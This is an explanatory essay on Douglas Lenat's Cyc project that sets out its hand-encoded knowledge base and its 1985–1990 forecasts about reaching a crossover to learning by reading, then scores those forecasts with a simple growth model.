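# The Cyc project's forecasts for hand-encoded common sense, scored against the record

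## What Cyc was and why its knowledge was to be entered by hand

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its purpose was to give a computer common sense, meaning the knowledge that writers of reference books assume their readers already have, such as that nothing can be in two places at once. Trained staff wrote this knowledge down one statement at a time in a formal language. The statements are called assertions, the things, kinds and relations they name are called concepts, and the whole store is called the knowledge base. A program called an inference engine draws conclusions from the assertions. Lenat and his colleagues forecast that about a decade of hand entry would let the system go on learning largely by reading ordinary text.

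Cyc began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. American electronics firms formed MCC in 1982 in response to Japanese competition (IC2 Institute, *R&D Collaboration on Trial*). Private companies provided almost all of its budget of roughly $55 million a year (National Academies, *The Government Role in Civilian Technology*, 1992). Lenat worked there with Mary Shepherd, and in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) he dated the project's start to September 1984. Around the beginning of 1995, the work moved to Cycorp, a company Lenat founded to continue it. He led Cyc until he died of cancer on August 31, 2023, at age 72 (Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, 2023).

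### Expert systems and their two faults

Cyc grew out of dissatisfaction with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment within one narrow field. Their builders interview the specialist, turn the answers into rules of the form "if these things hold, conclude that", and use a fairly simple inference engine to chain the rules together. Dendral, a program that Edward Feigenbaum helped build at Stanford in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. On one typical problem, geometry alone left about 43 million candidate structures, and successive additions of chemical knowledge reduced them to one. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) took this as evidence that a program's power comes mainly from knowledge of its subject and only a little from clever reasoning. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for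 competence at many useful tasks.

In *CYC*, an AI Magazine article usually cited as 1986, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two faults in existing programs. The programs were brittle, meaning they tended to fail on cases their builders did not foresee, and entering knowledge into them took a lot of labor.

Their example of brittleness is a diagnosis program with the rule that if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. The program could use this rule for a long time before a patient lied about a family history of insanity and the builders had to add an exception. They would then have to list the things people lie about, and revise the list whenever people became embarrassed about something new. The rule looked sound to the builders only because they already knew what doctors, patients and interviews are, whereas the program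 would run exactly the same if each term were replaced with an arbitrary code.

Cyc was meant to supply the missing background. An expert entering the rule would have to place "asked in an interview" under an existing concept in the knowledge base, in this case querying, which is linked to communicating and remembering. Those concepts have conditions: the hearer must understand the message, the speaker must want to send it, and the memory must be accurate. The inference engine negates each condition to get exceptions that nobody wrote for this rule. Perhaps the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to give the true answer, or misremembered. The mechanism is attractive, but the builders chose the example, and the conditions it needed were only a few links away, so it doesn't show how often a real knowledge base would hold the right ones.

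In a better-known example of brittleness, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that a skin-disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Stanford Magazine describes this as something that actually happened with Lenat's own Chevy.

Builders could already save some labor by finding a rule similar to the one they wanted, copying it and editing the copy. But an expert system with a couple of hundred rules seldom contained a close match. Builders also couldn't easily pool the rules of several systems, because each team had simplified time, space and belief to suit its own task. A very large, general knowledge base looked like a remedy for both the labor and the failures of specialized rules, because systems would have more knowledge to fall back on and builders would have more rules to copy.

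### What Lenat concluded from AM and EURISKO

In the years before Cyc, Lenat had taken the opposite approach, working on programs meant to make discoveries on their own. AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what might be worth trying. It produced new concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code, and kept the ones that its heuristics rated as interesting. This worked very well for a while, but then the useful results ran out. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the areas it opened up.

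EURISKO was meant to fix this by discovering new heuristics as well as new concepts. Small changes to the LISP code for a mathematical concept had often produced another sensible concept, because LISP is close to mathematics, but small changes to the code for a heuristic nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat designed a new language in which such changes usually made sense. EURISKO then found some new heuristics, along with designs for naval fleets and three-dimensional circuits, before it too reached a limit.

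By 1987 Lenat had changed his diagnosis. He and Feigenbaum now held that the methods in both programs had probably been adequate, but that the programs had started with too little knowledge to keep learning. They argued that a learning program first needed a large share of "consensus reality", the things everybody knows. Cyc rests on this claim, which is bigger than the earlier one about heuristics. Two programs that both started with little knowledge can't establish it, and there was no contrasting case, since Lenat and colleagues remarked that they had never seen an AI system try to acquire knowledge from a large, broad base.

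In 1989 Lenat saw two ways to supply the knowledge that had to come first. One was to work out everything that evolution has built into a newborn, put it in a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine like a child. The other was to write the knowledge down, which Lenat called priming the pump. He did not include having the machine read an encyclopedia, because reading already requires common sense. To choose the right meaning of "pen" in "the box is in the pen", a reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Programs of the mid-1980s could draw practically nothing from raw text, so people would have to recast it by hand.

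### One encyclopedia entry, worked through

The plan in the AI Magazine article was to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A larger staff would then copy and edit these encodings to cover the remaining 30,000 or so articles. The team first tried the three-sentence entry on coke, which describes it as a hard, gray, porous fuel with a high carbon content that is left after bituminous coal is heated without air and is used in blast furnaces to extract metal from ore.

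The stated facts came first. At the time, Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which resemble index cards. Each concept had one frame, with labeled slots for its properties. In plain words, the frame for coke looked like this.

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of | Solid fuel substance |
| Color | Gray |
| Ingredients | Carbon, in high abundance |
| Hardness | High |
| Porosity | High |
| Input to | Smelting |
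| Residue of | Coking |

Coking and smelting then needed frames too. The coking frame listed coal as the input, heating as the operation, coke as the residue, and the absence of air and a temperature above 550 as the conditions. Every slot and value also needed a frame, so encoding three sentences had already produced dozens of new concepts. Some slots turned out to be wrong. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamonds, so the team replaced "hardness" with a slot for hardness relative to other solid fuels.

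Next the staff moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it held. The frames for coking and smelting both included the fact that one applies the operation to the inputs under the stated conditions. This is true of processes in general, so the staff moved it to the frame for processes, from which coking and smelting inherited it. They also moved nearly all of a long description of how irrigation is done to the frame for transporting, leaving only the pipes, ditches and energy sources under irrigation. After that, they could enter evaporation, cloud formation and rain quickly, since each is a case of transporting water.

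The third stage was to write down what the entry leaves out. Lenat and colleagues listed, among other things, that half a piece of coke is still coke; that people class substances as fuels by what they do, not how they look; that using a fuel typically consumes it; that a process leaves its residue where the inputs were; and that nobody runs an industrial process unless they value its effects or products more than its inputs. The economic facts surprised the team. The entry doesn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke, and a reader who didn't already understand why would be lost. Each unstated fact could rest on others, but they reported that the chain soon ended in simple physics and human motives.

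The team also looked for knowledge that connects one sentence to the next. The coke entry has none, since its sentences could stand in any order, so they used a pair of sentences from the computer scientist John McCarthy: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. For a program to infer the same, the team needed assertions about how news of famous people travels and why people pass it on, and they ended up sketching a tree of basic human goals. They found all this knowledge by introspection. To check it, they collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and added whatever was missing when Cyc got one wrong.

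### From frames to CycL

A frame is a convenient place to record that coke is gray. It is much less convenient for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or for "every married person married someone". Beliefs about other people's wishes are harder still, and so are remarks about the assertions themselves. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave cases like these as the reason for abandoning frames, and by 1990 the project had gone over to a language based on predicate logic, the standard notation for statements about all or some of the members of a class. The project's language is CycL. With its names simplified, a rule in it looks like this:

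```
(implies
   (isa ?X Bird)
   (ableTo ?X Flying))
```

The question mark signals a variable, so the rule reads: for anything at all, if it is a bird, it is able to fly.

Birds can fly, but penguins can't, and nearly everything in common sense has exceptions of this kind. Cyc's builders at first attached a number to each assertion to express how certain it was. This worked badly, because nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.99 or 0.9998, and dozens of staff were inventing figures that would later have to be compared. The builders dropped the numbers, except where real statistics existed, and treated most assertions as defaults, which are taken as true unless there is an argument against them. If the knowledge base holds only that Pip is a bird, the inference engine concludes that Pip can fly. If someone then adds that Pip is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, the engine compares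 the arguments for and against, and a further assertion can rank the rule about penguins above the rule about birds. The engine then withdraws the conclusion that Pip can fly, but still applies the rule about birds to sparrows.

Some conflicts between assertions come from a difference in circumstances. You can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness. The builders first tried to remove the circumstances from assertions and put them all in one pool. Later they divided the knowledge base into microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that hold within one context, so that different bundles can contradict each other. One microtheory might assume daylight and healthy adults, while another might assume a story with vampires in it. Staff can carry an assertion from one microtheory into another if they also bring any assumption that the two don't share.

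The kind of knowledge Cyc was meant to encode also changed during these years. In the AI Magazine article, the plan was still to encode an encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues assumed that most common sense would surface during the first few hundred articles, so that encoding "Panthers" would require little that hadn't already been added for "Lions". By 1989 Lenat was describing the goal as encoding whatever a newspaper writer can assume that readers know. The sample assertions Lenat printed in 1995 are ones no encyclopedia would carry, for instance that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a table is not a table. Lenat called this automating the "white space" in documents, and by then most of the daily work was going into microtheories for situations such as a wedding, a camping trip or a trip to the supermarket. This change made progress harder to measure, because one can count the articles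 left in a desk encyclopedia, but nobody has a list of everything that writers leave unsaid.

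## What was forecast from 1984 to 1991 and how to score it

The encyclopedia plan didn't last, but it gave the project its first checkable targets. Lenat and colleagues listed eight at the end of their 1985 AI Magazine article. Three were milestones, which the project could finish, and five were "asymptotic goals", which it could only approach. For each target, they named a measure of progress and said what they would do, or conclude, if they failed.

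### The eight targets of 1985

| Target | Measure | If the team failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A language that can represent everything in the encyclopedia (goal) | How often new articles force additions to the language | Redesign it, perhaps as a simpler, fixed language with some awkward statements |
| 2. A graphical interface for browsing and editing (milestone) | Staff find and enter knowledge faster than with existing text-based editors | Try other displays, simulated guides or better text editors |
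| 3. Cyc finds and uses analogies (goal) | How often analogies help staff enter knowledge or get an expert system out of trouble | Rethink how analogy works, or accept that it matters less than expected |
| 4. One encoded article of each of about 400 types, making about 10,000 frames (milestone) | Number of types covered | No good alternative; rethink the entire project |
| 5. Most of the common sense behind the encyclopedia (goal) | New common-sense concepts needed per article | Let all staff add common sense, police its meaning, perhaps reorganize it around simulations |
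| 6. A large, lightly trained staff working on one consistent knowledge base (milestone) | Concepts added per person, and their consistency | Change the hiring and training; continued failure could be fatal |
| 7. The world's most general knowledge, beginning with a whole desk encyclopedia (goal) | Amount encoded, and rate per person | Accept a near miss; otherwise replan seriously |
| 8. Other programs improve when connected to Cyc (goal) | Gain in those programs' performance | Perhaps wait until Cyc nears full size, or write the programs inside Cyc |

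Only two of these clauses put the project at risk. If the 400 article types were still out of reach after a few years, the team would have to rethink everything, because restricting Cyc to a narrower subject would remove the breadth that was supposed to make it powerful. If lightly trained staff couldn't do the work, the team could either build an interface that let the researchers enter knowledge ten or twenty times faster or divide the work among other AI groups.

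The clause for the last target is much weaker. If Cyc failed to improve other programs, the team thought it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". This could well be true of a large knowledge base, but it also means poor results in, say, 1990 would hardly count against the theory. The clause on analogy is weak in a similar way. Lenat and colleagues remarked that if analogy mattered less than they believed, Cyc would need less specific knowledge.

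By 1990 Cyc had moved from frames to predicate logic. This amounted to a fundamental redesign of the language, which is one of the remedies in the table, whether or not anyone had that clause in mind. The change suggests that the original frame language never stabilized as the first target required.

### The encyclopedia in person-years

Lenat and colleagues expected that from 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 staff would work through the articles left after the first 400. Most articles are one paragraph long, and the team assumed that one person could encode one paragraph a day, which they called conservative. At that rate, 30,000 articles would take 30,000 person-days, or 150 person-years at 200 working days a year, the total they gave.

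The job would take 10 people 15 years or 50 people three years. Finishing it in the six years from 1988 through 1993 would take about 25 people, which was within the planned range. The schedule was therefore consistent if the daily rate was right, but the team had not worked at that rate itself, and its early articles had gone much more slowly.

Some evidence suggested that copying could help. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a lecture from about 1987, Lenat described an experiment with networks of concepts about professions. The team took about four hours to diagram the medical part, then about nine minutes to make the educational part by copying it and changing, for example, patients into students. But teaching and medicine are organized in unusually similar ways, so this saving of more than 95 percent is probably near the best that copying could do. In the same lecture,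 Lenat put the decade's work on common sense at about 250 person-years.

Lenat and colleagues also compared the desk encyclopedia with the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which they said had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long on average. They didn't propose to encode it, but their own rate gives the cost:

- 9 × 30,000 = 270,000 articles
- 5 × 270,000 = 1,350,000 paragraphs
- 1,350,000 ÷ 200 = 6,750 person-years

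Fifty people would need 135 years. A desk encyclopedia was feasible by hand, and a large one wasn't.

The total for the desk encyclopedia also depended on how quickly the need to add unstated knowledge fell. In the fall of 1985, the average article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the number would level off at about one for every ten articles.

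Their other figures fit this guess fairly well. They expected about half of the first 10,000 frames to be common-sense concepts. That is 5,000 concepts over 400 articles, or 12.5 per article, so the rate would have to start falling early. They also expected to have half of all the common sense by then, which implies a total of roughly 10,000 concepts. At 0.1 per article, the last 27,000 articles would add only 2,700 concepts.

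This is the most useful of the eight targets for testing the theory, because a rate that did not fall would have been visible within a few years, long before anyone finished the encyclopedia. In 1989 Lenat reported that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, but he gave no figures. By then the team was no longer working mainly through encyclopedia articles, so a rate per article meant much less.

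### When reading became a forecast

None of the eight targets was for Cyc to learn by reading. In the 1985 article, reading comes up only as a fallback for the seventh target. If the team was falling well short of the full encyclopedia, and connecting Cyc to other programs was going well, it might speed up work on a language program so that Cyc could "read" some of the remaining articles. Elsewhere in the article, language programs are among the things Cyc was supposed to help. Even the newspapers and children's stories the team hoped to cover in the middle and late 1990s were material for further entry.

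In his lecture of about 1987, Lenat described a "two step process" in which hand-built knowledge would come first and then make learning and language understanding possible. He said there would be time to return to those subjects after the decade of work on common sense succeeded. He gave no date for when Cyc would be able to read, and joked that language understanding had been ten years away from success ever since people began working on it.

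The earliest paper with a rough timetable for reading is the one from 1987 on thresholds of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three stages for the next three decades of AI research:

1. People slowly code a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once it holds enough, the system acquires more knowledge faster by reading and by absorbing databases.
3. When it reaches the limit of what people know, it goes on by doing research of its own.

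They thought the first two stages might each take about a decade. They expected a knowledge base of under a million frames, requiring about 200 person-years of work and $50 million, to improve performance significantly.

The timetable is inconsistent, so it gives no firm deadline to score. Lenat and Feigenbaum spread the stages over three decades, but they also wrote of carrying out the programme within the century, which left 13 years. Even the first two stages would run until 2004 if they began with Cyc in 1984. They were open about their low confidence in the timetable, and when they ranked their conclusions by strength of belief, they put the estimate of a decade per stage last.

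Two years later Lenat was much more definite. The knowledge base had about half a million entries, and he expected it to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, to about 50 million. He expected a "crossover" at roughly that point, after which it would be cost-effective to let Cyc grow by learning mostly on its own and from online texts. He added, tongue in cheek, that machines would learn on September 1, 1994, ten years after the project started.

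In 1989, Lenat wrote that the crossover "was and still is scheduled" for the ten-year mark, implying it was part of the original plan. The only support for this is his 1989 statement, because the 1985 article has a ten-year plan but doesn't mention a crossover.

The 1989 paper also uses the image of priming the pump. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had used a different image, a campfire too small and isolated to start a blaze. Lenat (1995) recalled concluding in the early 1980s that the only way forward was to prime the pump with a million hand-written axioms. A million is close to the 1987 estimate, which was in frames, but far below the targets of 1989 and 1990.

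The 1990 forecasts come from two articles. In *Communications of the ACM*, Lenat and colleagues said the project aimed to build a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms. In *CYC: A Midterm Report*, published that September, Lenat and his project colleague R. V. Guha expected the knowledge base to grow nearly tenfold in the next five years and the move to reading to come in the mid-1990s. They also argued that the project might be able to end after those five years.

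Lenat and Guha distinguished three levels of success. "Good" meant that the work taught researchers something about building large knowledge bases, even if nobody used this one. "Better" meant that the next generation of AI research used Cyc, and "best" meant that Cyc or something like it became the foundation for truly intelligent programs. They thought they had a good chance of "better" but did not say the same of "best". None of these levels specifies how Cyc gets its knowledge, so it could in principle have reached "better" while people still typed in every assertion. The levels should therefore be scored separately from the forecast about reading.

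The main forecasts, in order of date, are these.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Condition | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Team encodes about 400 article types in about 10,000 frames | A few years, before large-scale hiring | None | One article of each type |
| 1985 | Staff encode a 30,000-article encyclopedia in about 150 person-years | About 1994 | The 400 types are done, and lightly trained staff can do the work | Articles encoded, and rate per person |
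| 1985 | New common-sense frames fall from dozens to about 0.1 per article | After a few thousand articles | Team keeps encoding articles | New frames per article |
| 1987 | Under a million frames bring a significant gain in performance | About a decade | None | Not defined |
| 1987 | Reading becomes faster than hand entry | After about a decade of hand entry | Enough knowledge is present | Rate of acquiring knowledge |
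| 1989 | Knowledge base grows from 0.5 million to 5 million, then 50 million entries | Mid-1990, then end of 1994 | None | Number of entries |
| 1989 | Cyc grows mostly by its own learning and from online texts | About the end of 1994 | Knowledge base reaches about 50 million entries | Cost compared with hand entry |
| 1990 | Knowledge base grows nearly tenfold | 1995 | None | Size |
| 1990 | Project moves from hand entry to reading | Mid-1990s | Knowledge base has grown as expected | Main source of new knowledge |
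| 1990 | AI research makes use of Cyc ("better") | Not firm | None | Use by other researchers |

### Hopes, conditions and paraphrases

How badly Lenat did depends partly on which of these statements he is judged by. The 1987 timetable is closer to a hope than a forecast, since he and Feigenbaum wrote that the stages "may" take a decade each and believed this less than anything else on their list. The 1989 statement is a forecast, because Lenat wrote that he expected the crossover and gave a year, a size and a test of cost. The exact day he named was a joke, but he also gave the date plainly as the end of 1994 in the same paper.

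Lenat wrote that he expected Cyc to have 50 million entries and be reading by the end of 1994. He could expect this and still think the project was unlikely to change the world. *Doug Lenat*, a book chapter subtitled "a twenty year bet", opens with him asking how many people ever get a "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", and advising those who do to take it. Those odds are for changing the world, not for meeting the 1994 forecast.

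Lenat predicted both how large Cyc's knowledge base would be by the end of 1994 and that Cyc would learn by reading once it reached that size. A defender might also say that the second prediction was conditional, so it went untested if Cyc didn't know enough by then. But the forecast could still be wrong about size. If the knowledge base had only 5 million entries at the end of 1994, the idea that reading takes over at 50 million would be untested, but the forecast would have failed. If it had reached 50 million and Cyc still couldn't learn from text, the idea itself would be in doubt.

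The size also has to be measured in the unit each forecast used. The 1985 and 1987 targets are in frames, the 1989 target is in entries and the *Communications of the ACM* target is in axioms. One frame can hold many entries, as the one for coke did, so the change from a million frames to 100 million axioms doesn't mean the estimate grew a hundredfold.

Other people's accounts of the forecasts are a separate problem, because a date or a probability can change in the retelling, as the story of the car with measles did. Careful summaries also leave things out. Davies (1999), summarizing Lenat and Guha's 1990 book on Cyc, gave about 10 million entries for the first part of the knowledge base and 10 to 50 million for the second. These numbers are a useful guide to how many entries Lenat and Guha thought they needed, but the summary doesn't include a deadline.

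### The scoring rules

The rules below apply to the forecasts in the table and to the later ones.

1. **Whose words count.** A forecast must be in Lenat's own words or those of a co-author or colleague on the project. A direct quotation in the press qualifies, but a journalist's paraphrase can only serve as background.
2. **Forecast or hope.** "Will", "expect" and "scheduled" make a forecast if there is also a date. "May", "might" and "could" make a hope, and a hope that doesn't come true is not a false forecast.
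3. **Deadlines.** The forecaster gets the latest date that the wording reasonably allows. "Mid-1990s" runs to the end of 1996, and a decade counted from an unclear start runs from the date of publication.
4. **What counts as learning by reading.** The test is Lenat's own from 1989. Most new knowledge must come from texts or from the system's own learning, at a lower cost than hand entry. The cost includes the time people spend preparing the text and correcting the results, so a demonstration on selected sentences is evidence of progress but doesn't pass.
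5. **Conditions.** The condition and the result get separate scores. If the condition never came about, the claim linking the two is untested, but any dated forecast of the condition or the result is still a miss.
6. **Units.** Frames, entries, axioms and assertions are comparable only where someone on the project gave a conversion.
7. **Revisions.** A new deadline is a new forecast and doesn't cancel the old one. Repeating a forecast with the same deadline doesn't add another miss.
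8. **Results.** A forecast is met, late, missed or impossible to judge. "Late" is for things that did happen after the deadline, and "impossible to judge" is for those where the project published no figure in the unit it had chosen.

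## Why reading was expected to take over from hand entry

The forecast of a crossover depended on a theory of learning. Lenat thought people learn nearly everything by relating it to something they already know, so a program that starts with little knowledge will learn slowly and one that starts with a lot will learn fast. The argument for reading goes roughly like this:

1. A learner takes in something new by connecting it to what it already has.
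2. Ordinary text leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to understand it, so reading takes a large stock of unstated knowledge.
3. Each assertion that staff add by hand therefore makes later ones easier to add.
4. Past some size, the system can understand most of what it reads. Text then supplies new assertions more cheaply than staff can write them, and the staff become tutors.

The size at which this happens is the reading threshold.

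The first step came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. As Lenat and colleagues summarized it, people rarely learn "what" and usually learn "which", meaning that they find something similar that they already know and note the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is doing this, but with a poorly chosen comparison. The equivalent in Cyc was to copy a frame and edit the copy.

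The team hoped Cyc would gradually take over this work by using analogies. Suppose staff had entered an analogy between medicine and warfare, with bacteria as the enemy soldiers, and a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy. Cyc could then suggest a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions itself. By the last step, people would write hardly any assertions. In 1989 Lenat imagined them giving the system a graded series of readings, asking it thought-provoking questions and offering a good metaphor when it got stuck.

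### The principles of 1987

Lenat and Feigenbaum based this argument on three general claims. One of them, the Knowledge Principle, is that a program's competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of its subject. They drew this lesson from Dendral, and later expert systems supported it. Mycin, which diagnosed infections, and R1, which the computer maker DEC used to configure orders, both had very simple inference engines that worked exhaustively through their rules, so their competence had to come from the rules themselves.

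Lenat and Feigenbaum treated learning as a task that, like any other, depends on knowledge. They called this a Catch-22 because a program needs knowledge to gain knowledge.

"On the Thresholds of Knowledge" describes how a program's performance rises as it gains knowledge. Below some minimum, the program can't state its problem properly. Above it, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program is about as good as a typical practitioner. After that, further knowledge mostly covers rare cases. If reading follows the same curve, a fairly modest addition of knowledge should at some point turn a hopeless reader into a competent one. But the curve was drawn from narrow tasks that needed 50 to 1,000 rules, and nobody had shown that it held for reading across all subjects.

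The Breadth Hypothesis covers situations that a problem solver's specific knowledge doesn't fit. The solver then has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit might think of water pipes and look for leaks, or switch the circuit off and on. Text produces such situations constantly. The lead story in the Wall Street Journal on the day Lenat and Feigenbaum checked said that Texaco had "lost" a ruling in a legal "battle" and that the Supreme Court had "dismantled" its protection. Following this story about an appeals bond takes some knowledge of fighting and of taking things apart. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the claim a hypothesis because, they admitted, they had less hard evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

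The last claim is called "Knowledge Is All There Is". Lenat and Feigenbaum held that intelligent behavior does not depend on researchers discovering a sophisticated new control structure, the part of a program that decides which method to try next. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that strategies for choosing among these methods were themselves knowledge, which people could enter like any other.

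The forecast about reading depends most on this claim. If the claim is false, Cyc could contain every fact a reader needs and still be unable to read.

### Napoleon and Wellington

McCarthy's pair of sentences, in which Napoleon dies on St. Helena and Wellington is saddened, shows how much a reader has to supply. In his lecture, Lenat remarked that if you ask people who have just read them which man lived longer, they will be offended, because they think you have just told them. You haven't. They worked it out from facts that Lenat and colleagues listed:

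- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have some interest in it.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear about it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- A person lives for one continuous stretch of time.

Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death, so he must have outlived him. If he was in England at the time, he can't have been at the deathbed, so somebody must have told him.

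A reader needs more knowledge to see why it is unsurprising that Wellington heard of Napoleon's death. News of famous people spreads widely, and it spreads fastest to other important people and to anyone with a close connection, including enemies. European countries had also been in regular contact for centuries. If Napoleon's barber had died that day instead, a reader would wonder how Wellington found out. The team explained that each person in the chain passed the news on because listeners are curious and speakers like to seem important, and that whoever brought this news to Wellington might have hoped for a reward.

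Understanding two short sentences thus takes about ten unstated facts, which makes the claim that reading requires a lot of common sense quite convincing. The claim that people must enter those facts by hand before a system can read is less secure. In 1995 Lenat gave another pair of sentences, in which the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. Changing the verb changes who "they" are. He wrote that statistics about words don't resolve such questions, while a few facts about police and demonstrators make them trivial. Language models now resolve them routinely without anyone first entering the facts by hand. They can pick up much of the unstated knowledge that reading requires from the text they are trained on.

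An older objection to the same premise is that children seem to start from nothing. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that newborn brains are far from blank, because evolution has prepared them to learn the simple facts worth learning. This is reasonable, but it implies that something other than a store of written facts can get a learner started.

### A threshold or steady improvement?

Even if each new assertion made the next one easier to add, there wouldn't necessarily be a particular size at which the process changed in kind. If, for example, the effort per assertion fell by 20 percent each time the knowledge base doubled, then growing from 1,000 assertions to a million would cut that effort by about 90 percent, but the decline would be gradual throughout.

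The improvement that Lenat reported in 1989 was also in hand entry. His rule was that staff had to build complex concepts out of simpler ones, so they couldn't enter "lays eggs in water" until Cyc had the concepts of eggs and water. At first this only made the work harder, but it made it easier once the set of basic concepts began to converge. If hand entry becomes less work, though, reading has to become even less work before it can overtake, so the evidence that Lenat found comforting would, taken alone, delay the crossover.

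Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the speed of hand entry as a nearly flat line as the knowledge base grew. They wrote that it might slope down, because finding related concepts takes longer in a larger knowledge base, or up, because there is more likely to be a close match to copy. They said only trying it would show which. They drew learning by discovery as a curve that kept accelerating, and they expected reading to be faster than hand entry once a system was fluent. They had no measurements of reading when they sketched the point where it would overtake hand entry.

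A simple calculation supports a threshold better than the argument they gave. Suppose that understanding a passage takes ten unstated facts, as in the Napoleon and Wellington example, and that each fact has the same independent chance of being in the knowledge base. With half of all common sense entered, the system would have all ten facts for only about 0.1 percent of passages. That share would rise to 11 percent with 80 percent entered, and to 60 percent with 95 percent entered. Reading would therefore barely improve for years, and then improve quickly.

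This calculation would help explain why a half-built Cyc couldn't read. It also implies that Cyc would need nearly all of common sense before it could read, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that 20 to 50 percent would be enough. The real threshold is probably lower than the calculated one, since some facts come up in texts far more often than others and a reader can often manage without a few of them. Still, Lenat and Feigenbaum's guess works only if staff enter the most common facts first.

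### From having the facts to writing CycL

To learn by reading, Cyc would have to turn a passage into assertions. With simplified, invented names, the sentences about Napoleon and Wellington might come out like this:

```
(isa Death1 Dying)
(personDying Death1 NapoleonBonaparte)
(location Death1 SaintHelenaIsland)
(isa Sadness1 FeelingSad)
(personFeeling Sadness1 DukeOfWellington)
(causes Death1 Sadness1)
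```

A program has to make several choices to get this far. "Napoleon" could be the emperor's nephew, "St. Helena" could be the saint, and "Wellington" could be the capital of New Zealand. The final assertion isn't in the text, since neither sentence gives the reason for Wellington's sadness. Common sense, such as knowing that cities don't get sad, helps a program choose among such readings. But the program also needs to produce the readings, and then to find the ten or so relevant facts among a million others.

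Lenat and Feigenbaum thought researchers had, in a sense, already "cracked" language understanding except for the supply of knowledge. A team could get a program to handle any one sample text by adding the facts that text required, but the next page required new facts. This is good evidence that the programs lacked knowledge, but weaker evidence that they lacked nothing else, because the builders chose the facts with the page in front of them and the program never had to find the relevant ones in an enormous store.

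They knew that finding relevant knowledge was a problem. They planned to "finesse it for now" by waiting until programs were finding distant analogies through large searches, then studying what people know that lets them skip most of the searching, and entering that too. This is consistent with the claim that control strategies are just more knowledge. But it is odd for a forecast with a date to leave a central part of reading to be worked out after the knowledge base is already very large.

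Cycorp later built reading skills on top of the knowledge base. In *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*, Curtis, Baxter and colleagues describe a prototype written almost entirely in CycL. Much of the skill could therefore be expressed in Cyc's own language, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would have expected, but people had to design it. The prototype came out of a program to find out whether learning from text without human help was feasible, a question the forecast had treated as nearly settled.

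### A simple model of the crossover

Even if all the premises hold, it matters how fast the knowledge base would grow after the crossover. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Let K be the number of assertions in the knowledge base. Staff add h assertions a year by hand, and the system adds c more by reading for every assertion it already has:

growth per year = h + cK

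Reading equals hand entry when cK = h, which is to say when K = h/c.

Suppose staff add 200,000 assertions a year and the crossover comes at 10 million, about the size that Lenat and Guha's 1990 book gave for the first part of the knowledge base. At the crossover, reading also adds 200,000 assertions a year, so c is 200,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.02, which is growth of 2 percent a year. If hand entry stopped then, reading alone would take about 35 years to double the knowledge base.

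For comparison, in 1989 Lenat expected the knowledge base to grow tenfold between mid-1990 and the end of 1994, a little under five years. He expected this growth before reading took over, so it is a fair guide to the pace he had in mind but not a forecast of c. Reading alone would produce tenfold growth in five years if c were about 0.46 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 5). The table uses both values of c and starts from one million assertions, roughly the number Cyc had in 1990.

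| | c = 0.02 | c = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading equals hand entry at | 10 million | 435,000 |
| Added by reading in a year, at one million | 20,000 | 460,000 |
| Time to double by reading alone | 35 years | 1.5 years |
| Size after five years, with hand entry continuing | 2.2 million | 13.9 million |

With the higher value of c, reading should have overtaken hand entry before Cyc reached half a million assertions. Allowing for continued hand entry lowers the required c to about 0.39, but the crossover still comes at about 515,000 assertions. Cyc had passed that size by 1990, when its builders were still waiting for reading to begin. So in this model, no value of c gives both a crossover at 10 million and rapid growth.

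At the crossover, reading adds only as much as hand entry does, so growth need not take off. If hand entry is increasing the knowledge base by 2 percent a year at that point, so is reading. Lenat's 1989 schedule looks much more dramatic because it required hand entry to be close to a take-off before reading started. Going from 5 million entries to 50 million in four and a half years takes an average of 10 million a year. If reading matched that rate at 50 million, it would add 20 percent a year, and the knowledge base would double in about three and a half years. But for a staff of 50 working 200 days a year, 10 million entries means 1,000 per person per day.

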